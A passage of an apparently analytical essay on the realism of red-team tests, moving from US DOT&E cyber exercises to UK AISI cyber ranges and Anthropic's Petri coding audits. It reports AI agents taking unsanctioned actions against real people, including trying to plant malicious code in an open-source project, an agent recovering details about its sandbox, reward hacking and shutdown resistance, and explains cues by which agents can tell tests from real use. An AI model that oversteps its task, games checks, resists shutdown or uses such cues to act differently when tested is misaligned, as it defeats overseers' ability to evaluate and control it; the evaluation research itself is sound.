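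The attacks were less realistic. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* reports that the officers in charge of exercises usually let red teams break in and copy information but not disrupt anything, and usually stopped the opposing side from using what the red team had stolen. If the opposing side has the plan for a landing but cannot use it, the commander does not learn how much harm the theft would have done. DOT&E called the limits understandable on live networks, but warned that they might give the forces in training a "false sense of security".

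The warning recurs for years, usually with the phrase "false sense of confidence". DOT&E's *FY17 Cybersecurity* applies it to commands that train with little interference from attackers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, which covers fiscal 2021, applies it to "warfighters and leadership alike". Every exercise DOT&E took part in that year included a red team, but the officers in charge seldom let their forces experience the effects of a realistic attack. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says commands were still cautious and allowed only "controlled, low-impact effects".

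These limits leave a gap in the evidence about harm. DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* acknowledges that there was little data on how far attacks would spread or how long their effects would last. The office therefore estimated the likely damage based on the access the red team had gained. Its fiscal 2014 finding that at least one mission in every assessed exercise was at high risk is thus partly an expert judgement about events that did not happen. The judgement may well be right, but staff who lost their network might have found a way to work without it.

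Recovery is even harder to observe. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reports very few cases in which defenders recovered from an attack. When defenders had the means to detect an attack and recover from it, the process took longer than the exercise. The red team was also seldom allowed to break anything important, so defenders often had nothing to recover from.

Limits on a red team weaken the evidence from its failures more than the evidence from its successes. In fiscal 2014, red teams that played attackers of beginner or intermediate ability got far enough to put many missions at risk. A more capable attacker with fewer restrictions could presumably have done at least as well, so the finding holds despite the limits. In the Turbo Challenge exercise that year, skilled defenders and careful users stopped an intermediate-level red team from affecting the US Transportation Command's missions.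 DOT&E rightly counted this as a success, but it is not evidence that the command could have stopped an advanced attacker.

### Red teams weaker than the states they played

Even without restrictions, the red teams could not have matched the countries they portrayed. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E judged that most of them operated at a moderate level or below, and that none could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that the office could no longer use them effectively.

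Part of the reason was staffing. Private companies had hired away many of the best people while demand within the department more than doubled, and those who remained had little time to learn new techniques. Secrecy made things worse, because intelligence about advanced adversaries was often classified too highly for the assessment teams to make full use of it, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* report for fiscal 2023.

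In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared the red teams with intelligence agencies' reports on real attackers. The most common gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak tactics, unrealistic rules and no coherent plan from start to finish. Only some of these gaps are matters of skill, since even a first-rate team would have too little time in a week-long exercise.

A weak red team also makes trends hard to interpret. In fiscal 2017 red teams were finding it harder to break in, and DOT&E concluded that defences were improving. The red teams credited faster repairs of known flaws and better configuration, which is good evidence for that conclusion. But two years later the office reported that some red teams had deteriorated, and weaker attackers would also find it harder to break in. The fiscal 2025 report again says that red teams find it harder to gain and keep access, and in the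 same sentence calls for more resources for them. Nobody can tell how much of the change comes from better defence and how much from weaker attack without a red team whose ability stays the same.

AI developers may find it easier to keep the red team constant, because they can run the same old model with the same instructions each year and see whether the monitor improves against it. They would still need to run the newest model as the red team to learn how the monitor does against current abilities.

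Detection also varied with the attackers' tools and the size of the network. In fiscal 2017 defenders caught red teams much more often when the attackers could not use their preferred tools, so an overall detection rate depends on how often that happened. The successful defences that DOT&E observed were on small networks, typically with at least one defender for every few hundred user accounts. On a network with about 800,000 users, red teams found it easy to go unnoticed.

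At Locked Shields in 2012, a whole team guarded about 25 machines. An exercise on such a small network may overstate how well defenders can protect a large one, even if every machine in the exercise is an exact copy of a real one. An AI test has the same weakness if each reviewer covers far fewer sessions than a reviewer would in production.

### The Persistent Cyber Opposing Force

Real attackers can spend months inside a network before they do anything noticeable, while most of the Pentagon's tests and exercises lasted one or two weeks. In 2013 DOT&E and Pacific Command agreed that assessing cybersecurity once a year was not enough. Their agreement led to the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, a group of certified red teams that may work on a command's live networks year-round.

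The main innovation was a set of standing rules that allowed continuous work. The leaders of Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved them in fiscal 2014. A red team needs written permission to attack a military network, and staff previously had to write separate rules for each event, network and team, which delayed both tests and exercises. An Army office manages the force day to day and checks that it behaves as a real attacker would.

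DOT&E reports that the force found an important flaw in networks that support Pacific Command when no test or exercise was under way. The force gave the people responsible for the networks the technical details, explained what the flaw could mean for operations, worked with them on a solution, and later checked that the flaw was gone. Unlike a real attacker, the force thus keeps improving the network it attacks. This is good for security, but a second year's results then come from a different network than the first year's.

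DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report, *Cybersecurity*, makes the strongest claim for this approach. It reports that the force found serious flaws that had gone undetected in "more than a decade of short-duration, less realistic exercise events". The table traces the programme through DOT&E's public reports.

| Fiscal year | Extent of persistent work | What DOT&E reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Three commands approve standing rules | No results yet |
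| 2015 | Standing rules in place at Pacific Command and Northern Command | An important flaw found outside any test or exercise |
| 2016 | Same two commands, with others preparing agreements | Serious flaws that earlier exercises had missed |
| 2017 | Strategic, Pacific and Northern Commands | Flaws that would otherwise have gone undetected |
| 2019 | Six efforts | A number of critical flaws not previously detected |
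| 2021 | Six commands | Too few planners and operators, so the work was more "part-time" than persistent |
| 2023 | Seven commands, with three certified red teams | A six-month operation in support of two combined exercises |
| 2025 | Six campaigns | Red teams used access gained in one part of the world to reach targets in another |

The public reports do not give the number of flaws, the severity of each or the hours the red teams worked, though DOT&E's classified reports may include some of this. DOT&E is not a neutral judge of the programme, because it sponsors the force and has asked for more money for red teams. But it had also sponsored red teams in the short exercises, and had little to gain by admitting that those teams had missed serious flaws for so long.

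Time alone might explain much of the difference. Ten annual two-week exercises add up to 20 weeks, which a team working all year would match in under five months. A longer search would probably find more flaws even if the searchers were no more skilled and had no more freedom.

However, other things changed at the same time. Standing rules gave the red teams continuing access, so they did not have to start again for each event. Specialists also helped them. In one exercise in fiscal 2015, improved defences were holding the persistent force back, so two outside developers supplied more advanced tools to get it past them. DOT&E justified this by saying that the country being portrayed was thought to have better tools than the red team. The added tools made the portrayal more realistic, but because duration, access and skill all increased together, the reports cannot show how much each contributed.

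Some evidence suggests that time is a separate factor. DOT&E found that red teams with more time to plan and carry out their attacks in fiscal 2017 often discovered more flaws and better understood what those flaws meant for operations. But a command that gave its red team more time may also have given it more freedom. DOT&E had planned to concentrate its fiscal 2016 assessments on commands willing to allow realistic effects, so the commands it studied most closely may not have been typical.

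A cleaner experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same starting access to identical networks, and let one work for a week and the other for three months. That would be expensive with human teams and impossible on a live network, where the first team's discoveries would help the defenders against the second. On a range, staff can reset everything between attempts.

### The commanders' case for limits

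Commanders had good reasons to restrict attacks. A major exercise brings together large numbers of people to practise many things at once, and DOT&E reports that the officers in charge feared cyber attacks would distract from these aims or even prevent the forces from achieving them. If a red team disables a headquarters' communications on the first morning, participants may learn something about cybersecurity but won't get to practise moving supplies. DOT&E conceded that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to confirm that forces are ready for their basic missions.

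Live networks are also difficult to use because they carry real orders during an exercise, and damage to them could outlast it. DOT&E accepted that commanders should forbid crippling attacks where people's safety is at stake, but objected that they did so as normal practice. In fiscal 2016 it pointed out that no other part of the military would accept training in such favourable conditions. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered commands in 2011 to test their critical missions under realistic cyber attack within three years. Many commands took part in exercises without making cyber defence one of the aims, so the exercise's aims took priority whenever the two conflicted.

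The office responded by moving the most destructive attacks to cyber ranges, which it said might be "the only acceptable environment" for a full imitation of an advanced state. On a range, testers can safely carry out a complete attack, but they lose the real machines and users of a live network. They can combine the two by using the live network to find out how far attackers get and the range to find out what they could do from there. This works only if the copy fails and recovers as the original would, which requires functional fidelity rather than a close visual likeness. In fiscal 2023 the office was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some older nuclear command systems for this kind of work, and intended to have it validated before relying on it.

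Tests of the Pentagon's own offensive tools suggest how much a poor test environment can hide. Developers had mostly tried these tools in limited laboratory tests. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E sponsored more realistic, end-to-end tests against a thinking opponent, and the findings "differed greatly" from the laboratory's. The new tests were quick and cheap, and they revealed significant problems that developers could then fix. Without published figures, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the opponent and how much from the surroundings. But a year later, DOT&E noted that most such tests still had nobody defending the target, and that an adversary's response affects how far an attack spreads and how long it lasts.

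Some commands later changed the purpose of their exercises instead. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E reported a shift from "training exercises" to "mission rehearsals", led by Indo-Pacific Command (formerly Pacific Command). In a rehearsal, forces practise a mission they might have to carry out, under the conditions they would expect. If those conditions include cyber attacks, coping with them is part of the aim, and the old argument that attacks interfere with the exercise is much weaker.

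Persistent red-team operations helped make up for the short exercises. Before two combined exercises in 2023, three red teams spent about six months on the networks of several headquarters, using real intelligence to choose targets. Persistent teams can hand the access they gain to the red teams in an exercise, which then start where a patient attacker would be. DOT&E also designed war games in which leaders could face disruption that exercises did not normally allow. These games let leaders practise decisions but cannot test whether the technical recovery would work.

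The fiscal 2025 report's description of "low-impact effects" shows that better rehearsals did not remove the limits entirely. The office wanted to widen the range of approved effects without undue risk to real missions, roughly the compromise it had sought since 2014.

### Effort, time and permitted harm in a sabotage testbed

When a red team tests an AI monitor, the detection rate likewise depends on how hard the red team tried, how long it had and what it was allowed to do. If a developer reports only that the monitor caught 95% of attacks, readers can't tell whether a capable red team spent weeks studying the monitor or someone made a few attempts in an afternoon.

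It is harder to tell whether an AI red team is really trying than whether a human one is. The Pentagon's red teams were short of people and tools, but nothing suggests they were failing on purpose. A model that plays the attacker may refuse part of the task, misunderstand it or deliberately do it badly, and any of these would make the monitor look better. Developers can check for this by comparing the model with skilled people on some of the same tasks. If the people get much further, the monitor's score against the model is weak evidence of how well the monitor would do against a determined attacker.

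Time limits matter most when harm could build up slowly. A test that ends after one session cannot measure sabotage spread over many sessions, just as a five-day exercise cannot include an attacker who waits for three months. Longer tests cost more, but a developer can also have a red team continuously attack its real safeguards, as OpenAI now does by using models to test its containment. This most resembles the persistent force when the people operating the safeguards do not know when an attempt is coming.

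Serious damage is acceptable in a sandbox, unlike on a live military network. Stopping every test at the first harmful step shows developers whether the monitor noticed it, but not how much damage would have followed or whether anyone could have undone it. If a safety case relies on staff repairing the damage after an alarm, some tests need to continue until the staff have either repaired it or failed.

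## The UK AI Security Institute: AI agents on ranges and in sandboxes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models before and after their release. It uses cyber ranges to measure how well an AI agent attacks when told to. The agent plays the red team and, so far, nobody plays the blue team. AISI has also put an agent in one of its own sandboxes to see how much it could find out about its testers, which is relevant to whether an agent could recognise a test.

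### Why AISI moved from puzzles to ranges

AISI at first relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable computer to find a hidden string of text. A program can grade the challenges by checking the string. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why they imitate real attacks poorly. Most involve a few machines that run the same operating system and are all visible to each other on the network, so the player has little need to explore. The challenges rarely contain false leads, and few include any monitoring by defenders, although Ghanem would probably check a model's ability to avoid monitoring first.

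AISI found no existing range that quite suited its purpose. Ranges built to teach people often demonstrate one weakness at a time and make the next step obvious. Software can generate ranges, but it is hard to generate a coherent network in which a document on one machine explains something about another. Ghanem suspects that good copies of real networks are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending the real ones. A company that wants a faithful sabotage testbed would have to compete for the same engineers.

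### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network in 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. Counting steps shows how far a failed run got, while checking whether the agent found a hidden string shows only whether it succeeded. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

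The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The last of these introduced a harder range.

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
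| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

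The models clearly improved over the year, but some of the smaller differences are less certain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 completed runs versus 6 about 37% of the time. Three of the earlier version's ten runs completed all 32 steps, which raised its average number of steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6.

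Scores also depend on the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more might get further. For its shorter cyber tests, AISI deliberately sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. This understates what models can do but keeps results comparable over time, which matters more for measuring a trend.

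AISI acknowledges that these two ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that they do not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. Each range also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders.

Adding defenders could change the result a great deal. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attack at each of the 32 steps, a model that always finished the undefended range would finish only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance at each step, it would finish 72% of the time. We can't tell from the range's scores which figure is closer, because a model that works quietly can get the same score as one that sets off hundreds of alarms.

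### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI deliberately left the attacker a route to the goal in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still reached the goal in every completed run on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

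Some press coverage said a model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares attacking a network with building one. Five hours was also the time of the fastest run, not a typical one.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9 relay many limitations from AISI's own report. Most of the likely effects in the table are inferences.

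| How Zero Energy differs from a real company | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| It has automatic protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond | Easier |
| AISI turned off some Windows protections that worked badly on the range's virtual machines | Easier |
| A fault in the network set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Easier |
| Its security updates date from before September 2026 | Easier than at a company that updates promptly |
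| The network is small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Harder, because they could not download tools or look things up |

The missing Windows protections and the faulty set-up are both simulation artifacts. The faulty set-up matters more because it effectively gave the models a foothold inside the company from the start. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start from outside and attacks that start with a foothold.

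AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for ability on Zero Energy itself. A model may fail because of a small budget or a poor prompt, as AISI says could be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model cannot finish 12 times out of 12 by hiding its ability. The result is not a floor for success against real companies, because several of the differences made the range easier than a well-defended network.

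The perfect score also doesn't establish how often the model would succeed elsewhere, because all twelve runs attacked the same network. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this range, which is still high, so they are good evidence of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy. But they are a sample of one for hardened company networks in general. Insider-threat researchers had the same problem when they counted 70 insiders who repeated a few scenarios.

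### Which claims the range results support

The ranges support the claim that some models can carry a long attack from a foothold to its goal without human help. They also show that newer models get further than older ones under similar conditions. Zero Energy adds that two models can do this on a fairly well-secured network where nobody planted a route for them.

The results do not show whether a model could evade a security team or keep its access once someone started looking for it. They are also weak evidence of how the public versions would perform, because AISI tested the models on Zero Energy without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the range does not yet provide a comparison with competitors' models.

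AISI told each agent to attack, so the range scores don't show whether an agent would sabotage its work unasked, or whether a monitor would notice. They do weaken an argument a developer might make, that an agent is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm.

A warning needs less evidence than an assurance of safety. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), NCSC responded to recent progress by telling organisations that the "risk calculus" had changed for all of them. A company can reasonably strengthen its defences because an attack has become plausible, without knowing the attack's exact chance of success, but to show that its defences are already sufficient, it needs to know much more about how the model would do against them.

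### Test scores and practical effect

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked how much Mythos Preview's scores meant outside tests. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, including AISI's ranges, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The result mostly measured how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

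The evidence was less clear on finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. With that much more searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

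The maintainers of curl, a widely checked software library, had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws were left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws might mainly be that it made fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

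The same review also cleared up a confusion between versions of Mythos Preview. Some people had found GPT-5.5 about equal to an early version, but Anthropic's partners were using the stronger version that later finished Cooling Tower. An accurate test result can mislead if the model in use is a different version from the one tested.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This does not prove the tests wrong, because developers had restricted access to some of the strongest models, defenders were repairing flaws, and victims often discover attacks late. Ranges do not measure these factors, which all influence a model's practical effect.

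Other tests can come closer to real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, where the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest group, "Elite". The same model had a perfect record on Zero Energy. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but together the results are a reason not to treat any one range as a general measure of ability. The model also scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels do not match how difficult the tasks are for this model.

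AISI has tried models on a staging copy of its own research platform, a duplicate that engineers use to try out changes. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several. Nobody had planted these mistakes, so finding them was useful. But there was no complete list of the mistakes, so AISI cannot tell what share the models missed.

### When the range was connected to the real internet

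In July 2026 AISI learned that making a range more realistic can put outsiders at risk. It was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and had given the agents live internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

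Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. The runs were not independent, because staff cannot reset the internet between runs as they can a range, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online. Most of the actions also came from one sustained line of activity, so nine out of 43 should not be read as a 21% rate of misconduct.

In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. This may have encouraged the behaviour, though agents did similar things in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also could not tell when an agent understood that its actions were real and when it thought they were part of a fiction. This distinction affects what the incident shows about the model's willingness to do harm, but the risk to the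 open-source project was the same either way.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and changes to test design, and said most testing could resume.

### What OpenClaw learned about its sandbox

An agent can learn where it is even without internet access. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why AISI had deployed it. At first the agent had no outside connection except to the language models it needed. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes what the agent found.

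The agent learned the institute's name from domain names in the network configuration and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in another setting. Hardware identifiers and version numbers revealed the cloud provider, and the agent's own configuration files showed how AISI connected it to language models. The agent also worked out an accurate timeline of some of the institute's projects, using a list of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information.

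These traces are hard to remove because most of them serve a purpose. The network needs addresses, the agent needs settings to reach its language model, and researchers need names to tell their models apart. Someone checking the sandbox for realism might look at the files in the agent's folder but overlook the name on a certificate.

AISI told OpenClaw to investigate its sandbox, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn from a sandbox but not how often an agent doing other work would investigate. Such an agent might still find some of these traces by accident, for example when it reads a configuration file to fix a fault.

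The agent also reasoned that it was in a test, partly from what it knew about AISI's work. An outside evaluator's name is an especially strong clue because the evaluator is known for testing models. An AI developer testing an agent for use inside the company has an advantage because its name, staff and models would also appear in production. It could leave many authentic details in place and concentrate on those found only in the test.

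### Why an empty environment is also a clue

AISI warns that even when every revealing detail has been removed, an agent can recognise a test by how empty the environment is. Real workplaces accumulate old files, half-finished projects and messages about matters that no longer concern anyone, so a computer with none of these is unusual.

Suppose 60% of test environments have no history of past work, compared with 2% of production environments. An agent that finds no history is then in a test with 30 times the prior odds. If one session in 100 is a test, the probability rises from 1% to about 23%. The agent is still more likely to be in production, but one or two more clues this strong would be enough for it to conclude that it is in a test.

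Deleting a file that contains the evaluator's name therefore removes one clue but makes the file's absence another, unless similar files are also missing in production. The designer has to replace the file with something plausible, which simulated users can help create.

### What malware analysts already knew

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox to learn what it does, but some malicious programs look for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find any. Early sandboxes could be recognized by technical features of virtual machines. As analysts hid those features, malware writers began checking whether anyone had used the machine, because a machine that nobody has ever worked on is unlikely to belong to a real victim.

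*A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) checked seven sandboxes and three real machines equipped for AI work for 450 traces of AI software. Twelve traces were present on at least one real machine and on none of the sandboxes. Standard checks for virtual machines did not reliably separate the two groups. Many ordinary computers also have no AI software, so the absence of these traces would not prove that a machine was a sandbox. More generally, the study found that creating a convincing imitation of a used AI workstation took far more resources than detecting a superficial one.

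Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, apply this experience to AI agents, without claiming that agents are malware. They argue that an evaluator is part of the environment whenever the subject can observe its test conditions and adapt to them. Such adaptation can make a test unrepresentative even if the agent has no lasting goal, for example because its training rewarded different behaviour in situations that looked like tests. They regard the evidence that agents do this as preliminary, so the comparison is a reason to design tests carefully rather than proof that existing results are wrong.

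A malicious program usually checks for technical signs of a sandbox that its author chose in advance, whereas a language model can read the files and assess whether the whole situation makes sense. A sandbox that passes every technical check might still fail to convince a model because its only employee sends one message and never responds to the reply.

Aonzo and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an agent's attempts to examine its environment as a warning sign. This will cause false alarms, since agents also do so for ordinary reasons, such as finding out which tools they have. They also recommend running the same task in several versions of the environment and reporting the worst result. An evaluator can do this without knowing which version the agent finds most convincing, but the versions have to differ in the features that might give the test away. If the institute's name is on a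 certificate in all of them, even the worst result may come from an agent that knew it was in a test.

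## Anthropic's coding audits: real materials and implausible tasks

A company that tests its own coding agent can build the test from real instructions, tools and code. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using an auditing tool from Anthropic. The real materials made the tests considerably harder to tell from ordinary use, but hardly helped when the task itself was implausible.

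### An auditor that invents the workplace

The tool, Petri, uses one language model to test another. A researcher gives the first model, the auditor, a short description of the behaviour to look for. The auditor then writes the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model under test before any request), plays the user, and makes up a result whenever the model under test uses a tool. If that model runs a program, no computer executes it, and the auditor writes the output a computer might have returned. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A third model scores the finished transcript. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed its development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*.

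Having the auditor invent tools and results is much quicker than building a cyber range, but the auditor has to keep them plausible and consistent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI used Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research, the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results.

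### The realism win rate

Li and colleagues recount that Needham, Edkins and colleagues had earlier asked nine leading models directly whether transcripts came from tests, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). AUC here measures how well a model ranks tests as more test-like than real conversations. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. On Li and colleagues' newer collection, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

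Developers also count how often a model says it may be in a test. This is easy but gives only a lower bound on evaluation awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks in safety tests with the rate in real use, which at least accounts for a model that is suspicious in both settings.

Kissane and colleagues also tried asking a model to rate each transcript's realism from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, so a low score might reflect the model's general tendency to label transcripts as tests rather than a fault in the test. The scores also clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements hard to see.

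They therefore preferred the realism win rate, which always compares a test with something real. A judge, usually another language model, reads one audit transcript and one real transcript, is told that one of them is a test, and ranks the two by realism. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit transcript as more realistic.

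If a judge picks the test as the real one about 50% of the time, it is guessing and cannot tell the test from real use. At 5%, the judge is right 19 times out of 20. A rate far above 50% does not mean the test is more realistic, because the judge can then tell the two apart but has them the wrong way round. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found this with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the audit 66% of the time before they had tried to make the audit more realistic.

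If a judge ranks transcripts consistently, the win rate is 100% minus the AUC, so an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a win rate of 5%. But Ahlqvist and colleagues found that judges are sometimes inconsistent, preferring one transcript to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third.

### What real materials changed

In each of the five main scenarios, the model had to fix a software fault so that an automated check would pass. But the check contained a requirement no fix could meet, and the user had asked the model not to change the check. Changing it anyway is reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the model under test and, with extra reasoning, the judge.

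Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code, with an index for finding what suited the scenario. Across 50 audits, ten for each scenario, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs.

The real materials seem to have helped by making the audit less tidy, since the judge's reasoning described it as "too clean" much less often. This fits AISI's warning about environments with no history. The judge flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of. A partly authentic environment can therefore create new simulation artifacts, as Mahoney and Chan found when they mixed real traffic into the DARPA data.

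Some of the code suited the scenarios unusually well. For example, one scenario was about a fault in plotting software, and the library included a real fault in Matplotlib, which draws charts. When the researchers supplied less relevant code, realism fell only slightly, although the auditor more often ignored the library and invented its own code. The materials also helped on three ordinary coding tasks that involved no temptation.

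Real materials may help less outside coding. In conversations designed to test whether a model flatters its user, example messages from real users brought little improvement. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes generators whose opening messages were hard to distinguish from real ones, but giving one to a Petri auditor did not make the audits more realistic.

### Why the rate of reward hacking did not settle the matter

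Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly when the audits became more realistic, but the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. If the model hacked in about half of the audits, the rates in two groups of 50 would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more often in the realistic audits, but that result was also very uncertain.

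The audits may also not have been realistic enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident either that it is being tested or that it is in real use. A rise from 4.6% to 32.8% might not cross such a threshold.

Reward hacking may also be unusually insensitive to realism, because a model that has learned to get checks to pass by any means might do so whether or not it believes the work is real. Covert sabotage would probably depend more on whether the model thought that its actions had consequences and that someone was watching.

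Finally, two effects of realism could cancel each other out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an earlier effort to make audits more believable, partly by placing opportunities for misconduct later in the transcript and surrounding them with routine work. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. More realism might thus make a model less suspicious and more willing to misbehave, but also less likely to notice opportunities to do so. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to record both whether the model noticed the opportunity and whether it took it.

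### An unrealistic environment or an implausible task

Kissane and colleagues next tried a scenario in which a model is told it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent the shutdown. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, which had often resisted shutdown in earlier tests, and kept Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario to make it more detailed and believable raised the rate to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with real materials raised it to 19.3%.

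Souly and colleagues had already distinguished two reasons why a model might suspect a test. The environment may be unrealistic, for example because a tool returns an impossible result or the user behaves strangely. The task may also be implausible, because people rarely give a model so much authority or such a convenient chance to do harm. Better materials can fix an unrealistic environment, but an implausible task may be unavoidable if the test is about a rare, high-stakes situation.

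The shutdown results suggest that the task was the main obstacle there. But some of the 15 points may have come from a better environment, because a more detailed story also leaves the auditor less to invent. According to Anthropic, vague instructions had often led auditors to fill in the gaps unrealistically.

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the task from that of the set-up more cleanly. They summarised real coding sessions by AISI's staff and had an auditor re-create the same tasks, using an improved version of Petri that closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The best model could tell the re-created sessions from the originals only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. When the same set-up presented opportunities to sabotage research, every model they tested for this identified the audits more often than not, because the task revealed that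 it was a test.

Models can also suspect that real tasks are tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to judge harmful requests to be tests and ordinary coding sessions to be real. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, the models mentioned being in a test about 1% of the time.

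These mistakes make a suspicious model slightly less of a problem for testers, because if a model also takes the real version of a situation for a test, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to its behaviour in production. They also mean 50% is the right target only if the real transcripts are about as strange or harmful as the audits. An audit about shutdown could be judged less realistic than a routine coding session every time, even if it perfectly copied a real shutdown.

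### How much depends on the judge

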